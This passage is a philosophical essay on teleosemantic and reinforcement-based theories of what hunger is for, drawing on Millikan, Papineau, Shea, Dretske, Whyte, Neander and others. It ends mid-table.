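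Millikan and Papineau also describe the role of motivational states differently. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau treats a motivational state as a system that uses information. For Millikan, a desire is a representation that other systems use, much as a hearer uses an instruction. *The Language–Thought Partnership* (2014) gives a matching account of spoken instructions, in which imperative sentences function, roughly, to produce compliance. People keep using these sentences because compliance suits the purposes of both speaker and hearer often enough. The function of "Shut the door" is the same whether the hearer uses a hand or a foot. But, as with imperativism, comparing desires to instructions leaves open whether hunger is an instruction to eat or to get food into the body.

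### Shea on directive content

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives a similar account that does not rely on separating the systems that produce representations from the systems that use them. Shea calls imperative content "directive" and indicative content "descriptive", because a sentence's grammar can differ from its content. For example, "The door is open" can be a way of telling someone to shut it. The book largely sets aside conscious states, beliefs and desires to deal with simpler cases first, so it bears more directly on the brain states that control feeding than on the feeling of hunger.

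Shea starts with what he calls task functions, which are outcomes that a system produces robustly, in varied circumstances, and that some process has stabilised. The process can be natural selection or learning, as it is for Papineau, but it can also be the outcome's contribution to the individual organism's survival. An internal state R then has the directive content "produce C" if R correlates with C and the fact that R produces C is directly part of the explanation of how the system performs its task functions.

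The definition depends on why it is useful for the state to be active. A directive state is useful because it helps to produce C, so there would be no point in activating it if C were already the case. A descriptive state is useful because C is the case, or probably will be by the time the animal acts. Hunger fits the directive definition well, since it clearly helps the animal get food. It may fit the descriptive definition too, because it tends to occur when the body is short of energy, which is part of why eating at those times is useful.

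One of Shea's examples suggests a way to reconcile the outcome view with the behaviour view. An animal might have one state with the content "get sugar" and another with the content "move the right hand to a certain position". The first selects the outcome to pursue in the current context, and the second programs the movement used to achieve it. Both have directive content, because getting sugar and making the movement each help to explain how the animal does what it does. On this account, the behaviour view is correct about motor commands and the outcome view about goal-setting states. Hunger looks much more like a goal-setting state, since it can lead to almost any movement.

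Other philosophers would not give motor commands any content. Shea attributes to Carolyn Price the view that a state has directive content only if selection has favoured it for producing an outcome through a range of behaviours. Ward proposes a similar condition. Shea objects that Price's condition would exclude motor commands from the explanation of behaviour, although they are an important part of it. Hunger meets this stricter condition anyway, so the disagreement matters less for drives than for the frog's strike and the nerve signal to a muscle.

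Shea also considers the philosopher Imogen Dickie's requirement that a state is directive only if the system can detect when the goal has been reached and then stops pursuing it. This would exclude some drives, such as the constant hunger of Matthen's organism. In later work, Millikan uses a similar test to distinguish pure directives from states that also describe. In ordinary animals, the test might support the view that hunger represents eating, rather than nourishment, as its goal, since meals end partly because the body monitors eating.

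Shea regards the abilities to keep track of a goal and to rank competing goals as extra levels of sophistication. To keep track of a goal, an animal must compare a directive state about the outcome with a descriptive one. Rats can do something like both, but on Shea's account their hunger would have directive content even if they couldn't. This seems right to me, at least for the constantly hungry organism. It would be odd to deny that its hunger was for food merely because it never stopped wanting more.

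### Content without a history

Papineau looks at a drive's history because everyday psychology often leaves the drive's purpose obscure. In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying About Swampman*, he argues that people already classify desires by what they are designed to achieve, but have no independent way of finding this out when it isn't obvious. He compares the situation to a bicycle that someone now uses as a spinning wheel. Learning that it was built as a bicycle would explain why it spins cotton so awkwardly. History may well help in the case of hunger, because neither watching a rat eat nor feeling hungry reveals whether hunger is for eating or for food in the body.

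But if content depends on history, a creature without a history seems to have no content. The standard example is Swampman, an exact replica of a human being formed by chance from molecules in a swamp. Swampman would head for the nearest food just as a hungry person would, yet its hunger would apparently not be for anything. Papineau used to reply that teleosemantics is a scientific theory, like the theory that water is H2O, and can overrule intuitions about such cases. He changed his mind when a student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, pointed out that this seemed to make it acceptable to kill Swamppeople for meat. Papineau now replies that merely possible cases are irrelevant. Chemists discovered that H2O is the colourless, drinkable liquid in the actual world, and the possibility of a different liquid with the same qualities is no objection. Similarly, teleosemantics is a theory about which states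 play the role of beliefs and desires in actual creatures, and Papineau can allow that states without a history would play that role in Swampman. He concedes that actual Swamppeople would be a real problem. His reply saves the theory by making it less ambitious, since it no longer has to rule out every possible hunger that lacks a history. Shea still requires a history, but he holds that even a short period of interaction with the environment would begin to give a creature's states functions, and with them content.

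## The view that a drive's content is whatever reinforces behaviour while it is active

Suppose Swampman turns left out of the swamp, finds a fruit tree and eats. When he is next hungry, he is more likely to turn left. On the reinforcement view, this is enough to give his hunger content, although he has no ancestors and hardly any past. His hunger is for whatever event would strengthen his behaviour while he is hungry, and that depends on how he works now. The view grew out of a simpler idea, that a desire is for whatever ends it.

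### What brings an animal to rest

Russell (1921), in *The Analysis of Mind*, wanted a definition of desire that an observer could apply to an animal by watching it, and he took hunger as his model. A hungry animal is restless and makes movements that are likely to get it food. It continues until it succeeds or is interrupted, and is then comparatively quiet for a while. Russell calls a series of actions like this a behaviour-cycle. The purpose of the cycle is the result that ends it, normally by bringing the animal to rest for a time, and the animal desires that result for as long as the cycle lasts. Russell wanted readers to attach no other ideas to the words "purpose" and "desire".

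This definition does not require the animal to think of food. Russell considered the natural assumption that the thought of its goal sets an animal moving and keeps it going untenable in many cases, especially instinctive ones, as when birds build a nest and sit on their eggs. He describes the primitive element in desire as a push away from the animal's actual state. On his account, some sensations have a property he calls discomfort, which makes the animal move in ways likely to end those sensations.

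Russell's account also allows people to be wrong about what they want. He calls a desire conscious when it comes with a true belief about what will end the discomfort, but such beliefs can easily be false. If someone feels restless all morning, puts it down to boredom, and then finds that lunch ends the restlessness, Russell's definition implies that the desire had been for lunch.

But the wrong things can also end a desire, as with the drug that ends hunger without food. Chandler (2006), in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*, points out that a glass of sour milk can end a desire for food, and a lifetime of failure can end a strong ambition. Russell's definition allows for interruptions, but sour milk and a good meal both stop the person looking for food. Russell would already need to know what the hunger was for to count the milk as an interruption and the meal as the purpose.

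A desire can also persist after it is satisfied. In *Philosophical Naturalism*, Papineau (1993) gives the example of salted peanuts, where eating some makes people want more. He illustrates the opposite problem with sour grapes, where people stop wanting something because they failed to get it.

### Dretske on pure desire

Sour milk may end someone's hunger, but it doesn't reinforce their behaviour by making them more likely to reach for sour milk the next time they are hungry. Fred Dretske's account of desire, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), depends on this kind of reinforcement.

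Dretske wanted to show how an animal's reasons can explain its behaviour when its nerves and muscles already seem to explain all its movements. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates Dretske's answer with a thermostat that turns on the heater when the temperature falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Dretske calls the fall in temperature the triggering cause. It doesn't explain why the thermostat turns on the heater rather than the washing machine. The thermostat does that because someone wired it to the heater, and Dretske calls that act of wiring the structuring cause.

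Once pressing a lever has led a few times to some stimulus R, such as the taste of food, a rat learns to press the lever when it sees it. Dretske identifies a pure desire for R with the tendency for such links between perception and movement to form when the movement leads to R. The rat's desire therefore helps to explain why seeing the lever now leads to pressing and not to something else.

Ludwig objects that explaining actions this way makes them depend too much on the past. Someone who had existed for only five minutes could still explain what they were doing by giving their reasons, despite having had almost no time to learn anything. Ludwig develops his criticisms for beliefs and says that similar ones apply to desires, but this one is weaker against an account of what desires are for. A pure desire is a tendency to learn, and a creature could have that tendency before it had learned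 anything, so Swampman's hunger can have an object from the start.

Another of Ludwig's points is a bigger problem for the view that hunger is for food. A tendency to learn is sensitive only to the stimuli that reach the animal, so a pellet can strengthen pressing only through its effects on the rat, such as its taste, its texture or its later effects in the gut. Anything else with the same effects would strengthen pressing just as well. If the pure desire is for whatever does the strengthening, it seems to be for these effects, and real food is merely the usual way of producing them.

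Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, describes a related problem about the perceptions that come to control behaviour through learning. A bird has an internal state that makes it snap at things and eat them. During learning, this state partly correlates with houseflies, flies in general, prey, and small, dark, moving specks. Reinforcement learning is sensitive only to how closely each of these correlates with reward, so it gives no clear reason to say that the state represents one rather than another.

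Hunger raises the same problem about the reward, but an experimenter can separate tasting, swallowing and absorbing food, and test which of them strengthens the rat's pressing on its own. That makes the problem easier for the reinforcement view than for a theory that has to choose between flies and prey by looking back at what the bird learned. But several of these events might each strengthen pressing. The view would then imply that hunger is for any of them, or that a hungry rat has several desires.

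### The reward theory

Timothy Schroeder, later with Nomy Arpaly, developed Dretske's idea into a full theory of desire. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, quotes their definition of an intrinsic desire, which means wanting something for its own sake. To have an intrinsic desire regarding P is "to constitute P as a reward". "Reward" here means whatever triggers a particular kind of learning, so an animal can receive a reward without doing anything to earn it.

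During this learning, one part of the brain's reward system predicts how much reward the animal is about to receive, and another registers how much it receives. If the animal receives more than predicted, the behaviour that led to the reward becomes more likely, and if it receives less, that behaviour becomes less likely.

Arpaly and Schroeder give the example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer who happens to step back at the right moment. His partner smiles and the dance goes on smoothly. If Juan's brain responds with a positive learning signal, the smile was a reward and Juan wanted it, probably as a sign of approval, which he wants for its own sake.

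On this theory, Juan's desire is the standing arrangement in his brain that allows a smile to produce a learning signal. The signal lasts only a moment, but he has the desire even when he is asleep. This deals with the problem of the thoroughly trained rat, whose next pellet teaches it nothing. Pober describes an experiment by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues in which monkeys received apple juice if they pressed the left of two levers when a light blinked. At first, their dopamine neurons produced a learning signal when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had mastered the task, the signal came when the light blinked, and the juice produced none because it was no longer a surprise. The monkeys still wanted juice, and their brains were still organised so that unexpected juice would have produced a signal.

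The experiment doesn't show exactly what the monkeys wanted. Pober takes drinking the juice to be the real reward, and suggests that getting the juice was just another sign that drinking was about to follow. But drinking has several effects. Pober quotes the neuroscientist Roy Wise, who says that a banana's yellow skin becomes a predictor of reward after an animal has associated it with the fruit's taste and the after-effects of eating it. This leaves open whether the reward is the taste, the later effects or both.

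Pober accepts that desires belong to the reward system but thinks that Arpaly and Schroeder have identified them with the wrong part of it. Two examples illustrate the disagreement. Marge has never tasted frog legs and the thought of them disgusts her, but she tries some to please her host and loves them. Homer loved Milky Way bars as a child. As an adult, his mouth waters as he unwraps one, but when he eats it he finds it far too sweet. The reward theory implies that Marge wanted frog legs all along and that Homer did not want the Milky Way.

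Pober thinks both conclusions are wrong, but not fatal to the theory. Arpaly and Schroeder could reply that Marge wanted anything that tastes like chicken and didn't know that frog legs do. They could also say that Homer wanted a certain taste and was wrong to think a Milky Way would still provide it. These replies make it harder for people to know what they desire, much as Russell's account does.

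Pober's main argument is that desires must be active before people get what they desire, because desires prompt them to try to get it. The part of the system that registers received reward responds only afterwards. Pober concludes that to desire something is for the reward system to predict that it will be rewarding. Dretske's distinction between causes suggests an answer. What an animal finds rewarding shapes its later predictions, and those predictions then prompt it to act. Received reward could therefore explain why the animal's predictions lead it towards food in particular, even if received reward never triggers the behaviour.

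Arpaly and Schroeder considered identifying desires with predictions but rejected the idea because predictions, unlike desires, are true or false. Their argument that addiction can reduce people's responsibility for what they do also depends on this distinction. They think addiction makes the brain overestimate how rewarding a drug will be, which distorts an addict's predictions but not their desires.

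The dispute matters less for hunger. Pober's predictions are about the same things that reward an animal when it gets them, so the two theories usually agree on what a desire is for. They disagree about rewards that the animal cannot anticipate. A newborn rat that has never fed might find milk rewarding before it has anything that predicts it. Unless some cues for milk are innate, Pober's theory implies that the newborn does not yet desire milk, whereas the original theory implies that it does. The original theory seems better for a drive that must work from birth.

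Pober's version also implies that a creature could have desires without being able to move or feel. Defenders can reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that desires may turn out to lack the features people most associate with them. This reply is harder to accept for drives, because a state that caused an animal to learn but never made it readier to act would not be a drive.

### Whyte's definition

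Jamie Whyte combined the two ideas in *The Normal Rewards of Success* (1991). On his account, a basic desire is for an outcome O if O would make the desire go away, in a way that reinforces the behaviour that led to O. By "go away" he means that the desire stops influencing what the agent does. He wanted to explain what some desires are for without mentioning beliefs, so that he could then use those desires to explain what beliefs are about.

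Chandler sets the definition out as a chain of causes. For the rat, hunger causes pressing, pressing causes eating, and eating causes the hunger to stop. The end of the hunger then makes hunger more likely to cause pressing in the future. If each of these things happens, the hunger was for eating.

A hard blow to the stomach may well stop someone from wanting lunch, but it fails this test because it won't encourage them to repeat whatever led to it. Sour milk fails for the same reason. The result is less obvious for the drug that mimics satiety hormones. If a rat pressed a lever for the drug more and more readily when hungry, the definition would imply that its hunger was for the drug, or for the state the drug produces. If the drug merely stopped the rat from eating, it would fail the test, as the blow does.

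The requirement that the desire go away also causes problems, because eating salted peanuts doesn't remove the desire for them, and eating doesn't end the hunger of Matthen's constantly hungry organism. One could drop the requirement and say that hunger is for whatever reinforces behaviour while the animal is hungry. This gives the wrong answer for a rat that is both hungry and thirsty and presses a lever for water. The water reinforces the pressing while the rat is hungry, but we wouldn't say that its hunger was for water. Whyte's definition avoids this mistake because it keeps the requirement, and water doesn't remove the rat's hunger.

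One could also rule out the water, without requiring hunger to end, by saying that hunger is for whatever reinforces behaviour because the animal is hungry. Water would strengthen the rat's pressing even if the rat were not hungry, whereas food would strengthen it less or not at all. This version handles the constantly hungry organism better, provided it makes sense to ask what would reinforce that organism's behaviour if it were not hungry. It would also allow a reward to satisfy hunger without reducing it, which matters if relieving a drive turns out not to be what reinforces behaviour.

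### Unnoticed and imitation cherries

Whyte saw that his definition needed work, because people don't always notice when they get what they want. Suppose Prema wants some cherries, and someone slips a few into her handbag while she isn't looking. She now has what she wanted, but if she never finds out, having the cherries won't reinforce anything she did to get them, such as walking up to the person who gave them to her.

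Behaviour can also be reinforced when a desire isn't satisfied. Prema wants to eat real cherries, perhaps because she believes they are healthier, but she can't tell them from imitation ones that taste similar. If she buys and eats imitation cherries, her desire goes away and she becomes more likely to return to the same seller. By Whyte's definition, she wanted the imitation cherries.

Restricting the definition to normal conditions does not help. "Normal" cannot mean the conditions in which a desire goes away and reinforces behaviour exactly when the agent gets what they want, because that would use the notion that Whyte is trying to explain. It also cannot mean the usual conditions, because if nearly every cherry on sale were an imitation, Prema would usually be mistaken but would still want real ones.

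Whyte solves this by requiring that O continue to have these effects however much the agent's perception improves. If Prema could tell real cherries from imitations, imitations would stop satisfying her, so they are not what she wants. If she could perceive what was in her bag, the hidden cherries would satisfy her desire to have some.

Anandi Hattiangadi objects that this is circular, because deciding what counts as an improvement in perception requires assumptions about what the agent wants. Whyte could answer that an improvement is any increase in the ability to tell things apart, which doesn't mention desires. But then the definition covers too much. If Prema could tell individual subatomic particles apart by sight, what she would then find satisfying seems irrelevant to her desire for cherries. The relevant improvement is the ability to tell cherries from imitations, and it is relevant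 only because she wants cherries.

Better perception could also change what someone wants. Prema is now happy with cherries of varying acidity. If her sense of taste became much finer, she might come to want only cherries with one level of acidity. Most cherries that satisfy her now would then fail Whyte's test, even though her present desire is for cherries of any kind.

The same difficulty arises for the rat given a sweet pellet with no calories. If the rat's tongue were improved until it could detect that the calories were missing, the rat might lose interest in the pellet, or it might go on enjoying the sweetness. Whyte's test requires a definite answer, but nothing about the actual rat may determine which would happen. And if the improved tongue gave the rat new preferences, the answer would not show what its hunger is for now.

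Schroeder's theory avoids these difficulties because it appeals to what the agent represents. If Prema's representation of having cherries drives her learning, her desire is for having cherries. She has what she wants when there are cherries in her bag, whether she knows it or not. When she eats imitation cherries, she represents them as real, and this false representation triggers the learning. But Whyte could not use this solution, because he wanted to use basic desires to explain what beliefs are about. Schroeder's theory needs a separate explanation of why Prema's representation is about cherries and not about anything that tastes like them. It also leaves open whether the hungry rat's learning depends on representing food, a sweet taste or something else.

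### Hunger for an experience

A more recent revision keeps Whyte's original definition but changes the desires to which it applies. In *Success Semantics* (2017), Shojaeenejad discusses the problem case of fake chocolate with the same taste, smell and crunch as real chocolate, and argues that the most basic desire in this case was for a chocolate-like taste, not for chocolate. The fake chocolate provides that taste, which satisfies the desire directly, whether or not the person believes they are having it. The mistakes that caused trouble for Whyte therefore cannot arise.

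In a later form of the revision, these basic states are sensory inclinations, which include hunger, thirst, itches, and the likes and dislikes that accompany pleasure and pain. Each is an inclination towards an internal state of the agent. Hunger is an inclination towards the experience of taking in food, and an itch is an inclination towards the experience of scratching. An inclination has an internal state as its content if that state would end the inclination in a way that makes the agent more likely, when the inclination returns, to repeat what led to that state.

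On this approach, Prema's desires to possess cherries and to eat real ones are not basic, because whether possessing cherries or eating real ones reinforces her behaviour depends on what she believes. A vole or a baby can have a basic inclination towards a cherry-like taste without any beliefs about its own experiences. An adult can also have this inclination and be wrong about its content. She may think she craves real cherries and then discover that imitations satisfy her craving just as well.

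This removes the counterexamples, but it makes hunger about an experience instead of food. The sweet pellet without calories would fully satisfy the rat if eating it felt right and ended its hunger in the required way. So would a perfect hallucination of a meal. If hunger were for the experiences of eating, even a brain in a vat, with no mouth and no food, would get what it wanted if stimulation gave it those experiences.

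Defenders of the revision argue that a hungry animal still represents food through perception. When it sees a small, round, red object, its perception represents that the object will taste like a cherry, and this is wrong if the object is a painted rock. So the animal represents things in the outside world even though its hunger is only for an experience. But its perceptions distinguish a cherry from a rock only by the experience each would produce. To want real cherries, an animal must be able to represent something more, such as what causes its experiences. If it can't, a convincing imitation may satisfy its desires as fully as a real cherry would.

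This conclusion is easier to accept for cravings than for hunger. People who crave something sweet often don't care what makes it sweet. But hunger gets animals fed, and its connection with nourishment looks like more than a coincidence. A defender can reply that this connection explains why animals have hunger but need not be part of hunger's content. The rat doesn't know that the pellet contains calories, and on this view it has no reason to be dissatisfied when they are missing.

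The definition doesn't guarantee that hunger is for an experience, because it mentions only an internal state, which need not be conscious. If the arrival of nutrients in the gut ended a rat's hunger in a way that strengthened the behaviour that led to it, the hunger could be for that arrival, even if the rat felt nothing in its gut. The dopamine signal in the rat's brain is also an internal state, and it is causally closer to the strengthening than either tasting or digestion. Without a further restriction, the definition might therefore imply that hunger is for a learning signal. Restricting the definition to experiences would exclude the signal, but the restriction would need a justification other than that it gives the right answer.

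The phrase "experience of taking in food" already mentions food. Perhaps the experience represents food in the mouth, as some philosophers think pain represents damage to the body, but then a defender has to explain why it represents food. One option is to use another theory for what sensations represent and keep Whyte's approach for beliefs and more complex desires. Another is to explain the experience and the inclination together. On this account, an internal state satisfies the inclination. We can describe the state's effects on hunger and learning without saying what it represents, and its role in guiding behaviour then determines what it represents.

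### Papineau's case for functions

Papineau argues that we shouldn't look to reinforcement to learn what desires are for, because it is only one way of getting things. Suppose doing X usually leads to a result G. An animal that can notice this may do X because it wants G. In a simpler animal, natural selection can achieve much the same effect by making the animal want to do X for its own sake once X has led to G, which is what Papineau thinks reinforcement does.

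People can use beliefs about what leads to what, so they don't need every success to reinforce the behaviour that led to it, and such reinforcement could even harm them. Papineau has often satisfied his desire for chocolate by going to the corner shop, but he has never come to want to visit the shop as an end in itself. He concludes that people can get what they want without reinforcing the means they used, so a theory of desire based on reinforcement cannot cover every case.

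Whyte's definition requires only that getting chocolate at the shop makes Papineau more likely to go there when he next wants some, whether or not he enjoys the visit. This was presumably true the first time he got chocolate there. Papineau can answer that what changed then was his belief about where to buy chocolate. If a change of belief counts as reinforcement, the definition fits the case, but only by relying on the beliefs that basic desires were supposed to help explain.

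Rats that learn to press levers are a better case for the reinforcement view, since more of their behaviour may depend on simple reinforcement. But the view cannot by itself explain why some things are reinforcing to a hungry rat and others are not, a question suggested by Papineau's argument. Sweetness is presumably reinforcing because sweet things usually provided the rat's ancestors with energy. On the outcome view, that history is a reason to say that the sweet pellet without calories fooled the rat by triggering a learning process that exists because it helped animals get food.

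Defenders of the reinforcement view can accept this history and draw a different conclusion. Explaining why an animal wants one thing doesn't show that it really wants another. In *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, the chapter where he argues for functions, Papineau himself says that people aim at relatively short-term goals such as warmth, sex and chocolate ice-cream, although natural selection gave them these aims because they helped to pass on genes. Someone who wants sex doesn't thereby want children. Defenders of the reinforcement view can likewise say that the rat wants a sweet taste without thereby wanting energy. To resist this, defenders of the outcome view have to explain why getting food is part of what hunger is for when having offspring is not.

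## Which of a drive's many useful effects is its content

Hunger made the rat's ancestors look for food. When they found it, they swallowed it and absorbed the nutrients, which helped them live long enough to have offspring. Natural selection favoured hunger because of this whole sequence. Hunger would have died out if it had put food in their mouths but never their stomachs, or filled their stomachs without ever leading to offspring. The phrase "the outcome hunger is designed to secure" therefore fits every step, and a defender of the outcome view needs a reason to choose one.

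Other traits have chains of useful effects too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of antelopes whose haemoglobin changed shape. The new haemoglobin took up more oxygen, so the antelopes could move to higher ground, where the summer pasture was richer. Better-fed antelopes resisted disease, escaped predators and attracted mates. Each of these effects helped the new haemoglobin to spread, so each could be its function. The choice between them matters little for haemoglobin but more for a drive, because on the outcome view a drive's function determines what would fulfil it. A rat that has swallowed a pellet but not yet digested it has achieved some of hunger's useful effects and not others, so whether its hunger has been fulfilled depends on which effect is the function.

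Natural selection gave animals more immediate goals than reproduction because most of our ancestors couldn't have worked out how best to have descendants, as Papineau explains in *Is Representation Rife?*. But having food in the mouth and having it in the stomach are both more immediate goals, so we can't use this explanation to decide between them.

### The frog and the fly

The best-known version of the problem concerns perception. A frog shoots out its tongue at small, dark things that move across its visual field, and in the wild these are often flies. Some state in the frog's brain connects the sight to the strike. The philosopher Jerry Fodor challenged defenders of teleosemantics to say why this state represents flies and not small, dark, moving things. He assumed for simplicity that the two always occur together where frogs live, which would make the frog's visual system equally well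 suited to detecting either. The choice matters because a frog that snaps at an airgun pellet is mistaken if its state means "fly" but not if it means "small, dark, moving thing".

The first reply to Fodor is that functions are effects, so we should look at what a frog achieves by striking. It gains nothing by catching a speck of dirt. The brain state that triggers the strike is useful only when a fly is there, so the state represents a fly.

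This reply relies on the distinction between the heart's pumping and its thumping. But an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that the frog's case is different, because frogs caught flies by responding to small, dark, moving things. Selection favoured that response as well as the meals it led to.

The reply also allows contents other than flies. A frog gains nothing from a fly that it catches but doesn't swallow, or swallows but can't digest, so its state could instead represent something to fill the stomach, a source of nutrients, or even something that will increase the frog's offspring. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, quotes the philosopher Karen Neander's example of a male hoverfly, which chases females but leaves descendants only if the female is fertile and lives long enough to lay eggs. If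 his state represents whatever full success requires, he misrepresents a healthy female that a bat is about to eat.

Two well-known accounts of what perceptions represent don't carry over easily to drives. On Neander's theory, a frog's perceptual state represents what natural selection favoured its visual system for responding to. The frog's eyes can't respond to nutritional value, so the state represents something small, dark and moving. On this theory, a state's content is among its causes, but hunger is not about the mealtimes or energy shortages that set it off. On Millikan's theory, the state represents frog food, because that is what has to be present for the frog's prey-catching system to do its job. Applying this theory to hunger requires knowing what hunger's job is, which is the point in dispute.

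### Neander's test of malfunction

Neander also devised a way to choose among a trait's useful effects, which is to identify the effect whose absence would show that the trait is malfunctioning. One function of the lungs is to get oxygen to the muscles, but if the muscles get none, the lungs may be working perfectly while the heart fails to pump blood. If the blood lacks oxygen, the lungs are at fault. Putting oxygen into the blood is therefore the function specific to the lungs, which Papineau calls their peculiar function.

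Neander holds that, in an explanation of the whole body that treats the lungs as a single part, their immediate effect is to oxygenate the blood. The lungs do this by creating pressure differences in tiny air sacs, so the pressure differences seem to be a more immediate effect. But in her view, the air sacs belong to an explanation of how the lungs themselves work.

Papineau applies the test to the desire for sex. Natural selection favoured this desire because it led to sexual activity, and so to conception and healthy offspring. If a couple have sex but don't conceive, their desire may be working normally and the problem may lie with the sperm or eggs. Papineau says only the absence of sexual activity would show that the desire was malfunctioning. He concludes that the desire is for sexual activity, not for conception or children.

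### Applying the test to hunger

A rat that eats well but has no offspring may be infertile or may never have met a mate, and neither is a fault in its hunger. If it eats and still starves, the fault is probably in its gut or metabolism. The test therefore gives the outcome view a principled reason to exclude offspring, survival, recovered energy and absorbed nutrients from the content of hunger.

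It is less clear whether swallowing is part of hunger's job. Papineau treats it as outside the job of the frog's prey-catching system, because a frog can catch a fly and then fail to swallow it. Yet he says the purpose of his own desire for ice-cream is to make him ingest some. The cases differ because the frog's system governs only the turning of its head and the snapping of its tongue, while a person's desire to eat ice-cream also leads them to eat it. A hungry rat is more like the person, since its hunger keeps it eating as well as searching.

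The test works less well at the beginning of the chain. For eating to be hunger's peculiar function, a failure to eat would have to show that hunger was malfunctioning. But a rat in an empty cage fails to eat even if its hunger is working properly. The same is true of a rat with paralysed legs, or one that looks for food in the wrong corner. Papineau's own example has the same problem, because someone can want sex and have no willing partner.

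A defender could reply that the test assumes favourable conditions. If food is within reach and the rat's perception, memory and muscles all work, then a failure to eat must be due to its hunger. But if its throat and gut also work and it still absorbs no nutrients, then by the same reasoning that failure must be due to its hunger too. To conclude that hunger is about eating, the defender has to assume that the muscles work but not that the gut does. The only obvious reason for treating them differently is a prior belief that hunger's function ends with eating.

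Without any such assumptions, the test points to something earlier than eating. If a starving rat shows no interest in food, its hunger is probably at fault, so perhaps hunger's peculiar function is to make the rat ready to search and eat. But this readiness can't be what hunger is for, because a hungry rat already has it, and its hunger would then be fulfilled even in an empty cage.

Neander's point about the air sacs may help a little. We could treat hunger and the behaviour it organises as a single feeding system, alongside the stomach and the gut. The first thing this system supplies to the rest of the body is food. But a more detailed account would separate hunger from the perceptions, memories and muscles it works with, and the first thing hunger supplies would then be an urge. Papineau's definition of a peculiar function requires the most detailed account that still treats the trait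 as a single part, so hunger's peculiar function seems to be to produce the urge.

The test excludes late effects better than it identifies one correct effect. Excluding late effects still answers part of the challenge from the reinforcement view, because it explains why hunger is not for offspring. It also counts against the version of the outcome view on which hunger is for recovered energy.

### Is the standard account wrong about desires?

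According to the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, critics have raised two main objections to Papineau's account of desire. The first concerns desires with no history of success, such as someone's new desire to bury their broken phone under a magnolia tree. Hunger escapes this objection because it has a long history of success. The second is that the account fails to give a desire, such as a desire for food, one definite content. The entry describes it as controversial whether peculiar functions fully solve this problem, and refers to Schulte's paper on the content of desire.

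Schulte rejects the standard account, which equates a desire's content with its function, and proposes an alternative that he says gives desires plausible and definite contents while avoiding the standard account's main problem. If he is right, philosophers should stop looking for a better way to pick one effect from the chain and explain the content of desires differently.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carolyn Price holds that each trait has exactly one correct function, and sets out principles for identifying it. Berent Enç agrees that teleosemantics needs functions to be definite, but raises problems for Price's attempt to show that they are.

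### What does the rat have to eat?

Even if hunger is definitely for eating, it is unclear what the rat must eat. In Papineau's more recent treatment of the frog, the function peculiar to its prey-catching system is to catch flying insects. Bergman similarly asks why the function isn't to catch non-poisonous flying insects. No other part of the frog has the job of ensuring that prey is safe, so we can't use the malfunction test to assign that job elsewhere.

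The sweet pellet without calories raises the same difficulty. When the rat eats it, the rat's hunger, mouth and stomach may all be working normally. With no malfunctioning part to identify, the test can't determine whether the rat's hunger was for food or merely for something sweet.

In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga distinguishes uncertainty about which event in a causal chain a state represents from uncertainty about which property of a single thing it represents, and he addresses the second. He discusses a group of neurons in dragonflies that respond to a moving target of the right size and send the dragonfly after it. The dragonfly catches its prey about 95% of the time. If dragonflies hunted only mosquitoes, their prey would be small, winged, nutritious and non-poisonous, and all these properties would help to explain why the hunting was useful.

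Artiga proposes that the neurons represent whichever property best explains why the others occur together. Being a mosquito explains why the prey is small, winged and nutritious, whereas being small doesn't explain why it is nutritious or has wings. If dragonflies ate only mosquitoes, the neurons would therefore represent mosquitoes. But dragonflies also eat aphids, leafhoppers and many other insects, so Artiga accepts that the real content is something like "a mosquito or an aphid or a leafhopper", and so on. He thinks "a bug" would be roughly accurate.

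Another of Artiga's examples is closer to a drive. When honeybee foragers become thirsty, they leave the hive to collect water, which cools the nest as it evaporates. It matters that the substance is liquid, evaporates and cools. Artiga argues that the forager's brain state represents water, because being water explains all these properties. This is a plausible way to choose between "water" and "coolant", but it doesn't settle whether the forager's thirst is for finding water, bringing it home or cooling the nest.

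Artiga adapts his proposal from Martínez, who holds that a state like the dragonfly's represents a natural kind, whose members share properties for an underlying reason. Artiga objects that animals can also represent properties such as redness, which may not belong to any such kind. The objection matters for drives too, because a cold animal seeks warmth, and warmth is not a kind in the way mosquitoes are.

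Artiga's theory is about signals that carry information, and he says it may need changes to cover desires. If we apply it to hunger anyway, it supports the idea that the sweet pellet fooled the rat. The rat's ancestors ate seeds, fruit and insects. Being a seed explains why something is both nutritious and attractive to a rat, so hunger would be for seeds, fruit, insects and the like. A sweet pellet without calories is none of these, but neither is the nutritious pellet that an experimenter normally gives the rat. The rat might come to hunger for pellets after eating some, but on this account its first pellet would leave its hunger unfulfilled, however well it nourished the rat. Calling all these things "food" avoids this result only if "food" means something like "whatever nourishes", which is not the property that Artiga's rule picked out.

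The rule doesn't help with the chain of events either. Finding food helps to explain swallowing it, and swallowing it helps to explain absorbing nutrients, but not the other way round. If hunger's content were whichever effect best explained the others, it would be the earliest one, which may again be the urge to eat.

### More than one content

Perhaps there is no single answer. In *Is Representation Rife?*, Papineau allows that the frog's state may have different contents relative to different systems. It represents a fly as part of the system that catches prey, something to fill the stomach as part of the larger system that gets prey into the stomach, and a source of nutrients as part of the system that digests prey. Neander's test can give each system a definite function without showing which system the state really belongs to.

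Papineau once thought that a drive could settle the matter. If the frog struck at flies only when it wasn't full of them, this might show it had a simple desire with a definite aim. He later rejected the idea because the drive would belong to the same overlapping systems. The frog's hunger might therefore be for catching flies, filling its stomach or getting nutrients, depending on which system we considered. Papineau makes an exception for animals in which beliefs and desires form an integrated system. In his more recent work, he gives even the frog's state a single content.

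Bergman defends the view that some representations have indeterminate content. A theory would fail if it left a representation's content so open that no use of the representation could be a mistake. But vague words show that indeterminacy can be limited and harmless. No exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, yet calling a man with a full head of hair bald is wrong, and people use the word without trouble. Similarly, the frog's state might represent a fly, frog food, or a small, dark, moving thing, but it doesn't represent a distant helicopter.

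Bergman deliberately leaves desires aside, but the comparison with vagueness works well for hunger. Some cases are clear on every reading, and others depend on which effect hunger is for:

| What happens to the hungry rat | Does it eat? | Does food enter its body? | Does it absorb nutrients? |
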